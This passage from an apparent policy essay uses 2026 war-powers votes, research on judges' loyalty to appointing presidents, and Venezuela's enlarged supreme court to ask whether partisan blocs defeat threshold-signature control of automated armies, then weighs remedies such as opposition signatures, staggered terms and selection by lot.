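The best statistical evidence that party affects military decisions is in Howell and Pevehouse's *Presidents, Congress, and the Use of Force*. They counted how often presidents used force in each quarter from 1945 to 2000 and compared the counts with party strength in Congress. Major uses of force were clearly related to party strength, but minor ones were not. In a later book, *While Dangers Gather*, they found that presidents used force less often when their opponents controlled Congress. Party mattered most for large deployments to places of less strategic importance. Congress often influenced presidents by raising doubts in public, and seldom by passing laws.

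Party control of Congress was not randomly assigned, so something else could explain part of the pattern. A reviewer in *Book Reviews* complains that Howell and Pevehouse neglect how foreign targets respond. Foreign governments may behave differently when they see a divided Washington, which would change how many crises the president has to answer. The lack of an effect on minor uses of force is more worrying for automated armies, because Congress may treat even a large operation as minor if machines put few Americans at risk.

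Votes in 2025 and 2026 on resolutions to limit military action against Venezuela and Iran provide more recent evidence, from a period when Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers. The Senate rejected a resolution on Iran in June 2025, according to PolitiFact, and Truthout reported that the House rejected resolutions on Venezuela that December. The table covers selected Senate votes in 2026 and counts two allied independents as Democrats.

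| Date | Country | For–against limits | Republicans for | Democrats against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 8 | Venezuela | 52–47 | 5 | 0 |
| January 14 | Venezuela | 50–50, then the vice president voted against | 3 | 0 |
| March 18 | Iran | 47–53 | 1 | 1 |
| May 19 | Iran | 50–47 | 4 | 1 |
| June 23 | Iran | 50–48 | 4 | 1 |
| July 30 | Iran | 49–50 | 3 | 1 |
| September 24 | Iran | 49–50 | 4 | 1 |
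| November 19 | Iran | 48–51 | 3 | 1 |

The June 23 resolution was non-binding, and the two successful votes in January and May only advanced a measure to its next stage. No more than four Republican senators supported any of the Iran measures in the table, compared with eight of the 53 who voted to limit action against Iran in February 2020, when Trump was also president.

The House changed more. In March, Republican leaders blocked an Iran resolution 219–212, with two Republicans and four Democrats voting against most of their party, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. By September 15, the House had voted 220–204 to end the war, with seven Republicans joining every Democrat who voted, according to the Associated Press' *House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026).

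A few dissenters can decide a vote in a closely divided chamber, but they would probably not be among a handful of key holders. Three holders drawn at random from the 53 Republican senators would have had a 21% chance of including at least one of the four who supported the June resolution. In practice, party leaders would probably fill the posts, and none of them were among the dissenters. Elinson's point about conflict within parties therefore applies more strongly to a legislature than to a committee of five.

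### Why holders from one party agree

These votes do not prove that Republicans would have approved an improper order. Many may have sincerely thought the war was right, since people who join the same party often agree. A bloc can also form because its members fear the same voters, rely on the same information or have made a deal in advance. The remedy depends on why the bloc formed, though the calculation for any one order is the same in each case.

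Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana had withheld his support from earlier Iran resolutions, but he voted to advance one a few days after losing his party's primary in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Senate advances Iran war powers bill as Cassidy flips after primary loss* (2026) described him as having nothing left to lose. His switch fits the theory that Republicans feared primary voters loyal to Trump. But Cassidy gave another reason, that the administration had left Congress "in the dark" (quoted in Fox News' *Senate Republicans narrowly block Democrats' effort to end Iran conflict*).

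On June 24, the day after he helped pass the non-binding resolution, Cassidy had a shouting match with Trump at a lunch for Republican senators. Vice President Vance and special envoy Steve Witkoff later briefed Cassidy on Iran, and that night he voted to block a binding measure, according to ABC News' *In reversal, Senate votes to block war powers resolution* (2026). The briefing may have persuaded him, or the pressure may have worked for some reason other than fear of a primary, which he no longer faced.

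The January votes on Venezuela are similarly hard to interpret. After five Republicans supported the resolution, Trump said they should never be elected again, although only one of them, Susan Collins, faced re-election in 2026 (Council on Foreign Relations' *The Senate Moves to Limit Trump on Venezuela*). Josh Hawley and Todd Young then changed sides under what The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called intense pressure. Young explained on X that he had been assured no American troops were in Venezuela, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had agreed to appear before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (NOTUS).

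Senators Cassidy and Young changed their votes after hearing from the administration whose powers they were voting on. If officials had misled them, their independence would not have helped much. Key holders could be misled in the same way, so they need their own sources of information.

Fear of voters calls for a different remedy, such as a single long term or a secret decision. A threshold signature can conceal which holders signed, so a holder could refuse without becoming a target. But the public could not hold anyone responsible for an improper order. Secrecy would also help holders hide a corrupt deal, although the buyer would find it harder to check whether they kept their promises.

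Members of Congress from competitive states and districts may fear general elections more. Of the three Republicans who became supporters in the House's September vote, two held contested seats in Iowa and the third was retiring. In the Senate, Thom Tillis, who was also not seeking re-election, supported limits on the Iran war for the first time that month (DeCamp 2026, *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*). Not facing voters again can make dissent easier, but it doesn't make it reliable. Neither Tillis nor Cassidy was among the three Republicans who supported the November resolution.

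### Judges and the presidents who appoint them

Presidents choose judges and usually prefer people who share their view of the law. In *Supreme Court Justices' Loyalty to the President* (2016), Lee Epstein and Eric Posner tried to separate loyalty from ideology by comparing the same justices' votes under different presidents between 1937 and 2014. Justices voted for the government more often while the president who had appointed them was in office than under later presidents, even those of the same party. The effect was much stronger among Democratic appointees.

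The pattern is starker in appeals court votes from Trump's second term. A *New York Times* analysis published in January 2026 found that the judges he had appointed to those courts voted to let his policies take effect 133 times and against them 12 times, or 92% in his favour. This doesn't establish loyalty, because a president can appoint judges who already believe in broad executive power, and because the government chooses which of its defeats to appeal. But a president who needs a judge's signature can get it as easily from a judge who sincerely agrees as from a loyal one.

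The Supreme Court's record is more mixed. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the justices split six to three by the party of the president who appointed them. But at least three Republican appointees must have joined the six-vote majority that blocked the National Guard's deployment in Chicago, because the Court has only three Democratic appointees. In 1952, Democratic presidents had appointed all nine justices, yet six of them, including two of President Truman's own appointees, ruled against his seizure of the steel mills. Judges probably vote together less than legislators from one party do, but an approval rule should not treat them as independent of whoever appointed them.

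### Venezuela's enlarged court

A government can gain control of a court by adding judges, without persuading or dismissing the existing ones. In 2004 Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal had 20 members, and observers thought they were about evenly split between supporters and opponents of President Hugo Chávez. In May the legislature, where his supporters had a narrow majority, passed a law that raised the number to 32. The law also allowed a simple majority to appoint justices if repeated attempts to reach two-thirds had failed. In December the legislature filled the 12 new seats and five vacancies, mostly with the government's allies. Filling only the new seats with allies could turn a 10–10 court into one with 22 supporters and 10 opponents.

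In *El TSJ al servicio de la revolución* (2014), Antonio Canova and three other Venezuelan lawyers reviewed more than 45,000 of the court's rulings from the following years and reported that none went against the government. The lawyers were critics of the government, and many of the rulings concerned routine matters, but the absence of any ruling against it is still remarkable. In 2020 the same court replaced the leaders of several opposition parties. A government that controls the court can therefore take over a key share reserved for the opposition by having the court replace the opposition's leaders.

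Requiring a fixed number of signatures protects against dismissals but makes it easier for a party to gain control by adding keyholders. Suppose a president's party has three of seven keyholders and an order needs five signatures. If the president's allies create two more seats and fill both, the party has five of nine and can approve orders alone. The law and the weapons' software therefore have to fix the number of keyholders as well as the number of signatures.

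### What the November 2026 midterms changed

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Balance of power latest*), but Republicans control both the presidency and Congress until the new Congress meets in January 2027. The defeat did not immediately change how Republicans voted. On November 19, the Senate rejected another resolution to curb Trump's Iran war powers, 51–48, with only three Republicans in favour (The Jerusalem Post, *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*).

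From January Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, 11 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. They will be able to pass a binding resolution to end a war, but Trump can veto it. Their powers are firmer where they do not need his agreement. They can investigate, and a majority in either chamber can refuse to pay for new weapons. The Senate can also reject his nominees to replace officials he has dismissed.

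The election would also have changed who held shares in several of the nuclear proposals:

- Gronlund and colleagues require the agreement of the Speaker, who was a Republican in 2026 and will be a Democrat.
- O'Hanlon's six congressional leaders included four Republicans, enough to approve a strike without the opposition. The new group will include four Democrats.
- Stone's committee would still have seven members from each party.

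Suppose an automated army obeyed any order signed by at least four of five people: the president, the defense secretary, the Speaker, the Senate majority leader and a judge. (In the United States this would need a constitutional amendment.) In 2026 the first four belonged to one party, so the president could have issued an improper order whenever the other three agreed. From January 2027, with Democrats leading both chambers, the president and defense secretary would need two more signatures. If the two Democratic leaders always decide alike and approve an improper order 10% of the time, the order goes through 10% of the time. But they could also block every justified order. The same rule would therefore give the president's party nearly complete control before the election and give the opposition a veto after it.

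State key holders would have changed too. Democrats gained six governorships, which gives them 30 of the 50. If the governor of the state where the machines operate had to sign, the key holder would be from the opposition in those 30 states but still a Republican in the other 20.

### Ways to break up a bloc

Requiring an opposition signature is the most direct remedy. In the table of approval rules, when a bloc approves 80% of improper orders, adding a named outsider to a 3-of-5 rule reduces the share that succeed from 80% to 8%, but raises the share of justified orders blocked from 10% to 19%. The deadlock gets worse if the opposition holder bargains. Adding two independent holders and requiring five of seven signatures gives lower rates of both errors, but a government would have to find four people whom the bloc does not influence. Requiring an opposition signature also has a legitimacy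 problem, because it gives a party that has just lost an election a veto over the winner.

Staggered terms delay a bloc but do not prevent it. In the earlier example of seven staggered 14-year terms and a threshold of five, a party cannot fill five seats in eight years in the presidency. If it wins three presidential elections in a row, it fills six and can then approve orders alone. Republicans won three in a row in the 1980s, and Democrats won five from 1932 to 1948. *The New Separation of Powers* (Ackerman, 2000) asks how many elections a movement should have to win before it gets full power. Staggered terms can set that number, but only if each replacement for a holder who dies or resigns serves just the rest of the term. Otherwise, holders could choose to retire when their own party held the presidency.

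The delay is also a drawback when voters change their minds. If the other party wins the presidency, it fills at most two seats in its first four years. Throughout that time, the new president needs at least three signatures from the defeated party's appointees. This may be acceptable for deployments at home, but it would be hard to defend if those appointees blocked the response to an attack.

Choosing holders by lot makes it harder to pack the group or bribe its members in advance. Suppose five holders are drawn at random from the Senate and four must sign, with Republicans always signing the president's orders and Democrats never doing so. With the 53 Republicans in the Senate in 2026, the chance of drawing at least four is 22%. With the 44 who will sit from January, it is 12%. This is a much smaller change than the election makes to the Speaker's post, which gets a new holder. But if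 the president can request a new draw after each refusal, the chance of success within five draws is 71% with 53 Republicans, so the first group's refusal has to bind later groups too.

Other governments have drawn lots to weaken factions. From 1268, Venice chose its head of state, the doge, through several rounds of lots and votes, so that no family could easily predict who would make the final choice. Athens filled most offices by lot but elected its generals, because it expected them to have military skill. Holders of command keys would also need skill, so a government could draw them from a pool of people with training and security clearances, but whoever selected the pool could fill it with allies. In the United States, officers of the executive branch would also need a constitutional appointment before entering a draw. If five keyholders drawn by lot blocked an order that most people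 supported, voters would not have chosen them and could not vote them out.

Choosing keyholders by lot also works badly when the plotter's party dominates the pool. If 80% of a large pool would sign, a random draw of five people has a 74% chance of including at least four who would. Reserving some places for each party avoids this, but someone then has to decide who counts as a member of each party.

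Key holders elected by different electorates have a public mandate and don't depend on one president's appointments. In 2026 Kansas had a Democratic governor and a Republican attorney general, whom voters elected separately, and Nevada had the reverse. Two such officials have to persuade different majorities, and neither can dismiss the other. But holders with different electorates can still belong to the same party. If control of the House, the Senate and the presidency were three independent coin tosses, one party would hold all three 25% of the time. The actual figure since 1969 is about 31%. National opinion can also move every contest in the same direction, as it did in November 2026, when Democrats gained in the House, the Senate and the governorships.

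When different electorates choose rivals to lead different branches, each rival can claim to speak for the people. The political scientist Juan Linz thought this was a basic danger of presidential government, because no democratic principle settles which of the two should prevail. He warned that in some Latin American countries the armed forces had stepped in to settle such disputes. With an automated army, each rival might hold a share of the command key and refuse to sign the other's orders, leaving the machines to follow their default instructions.
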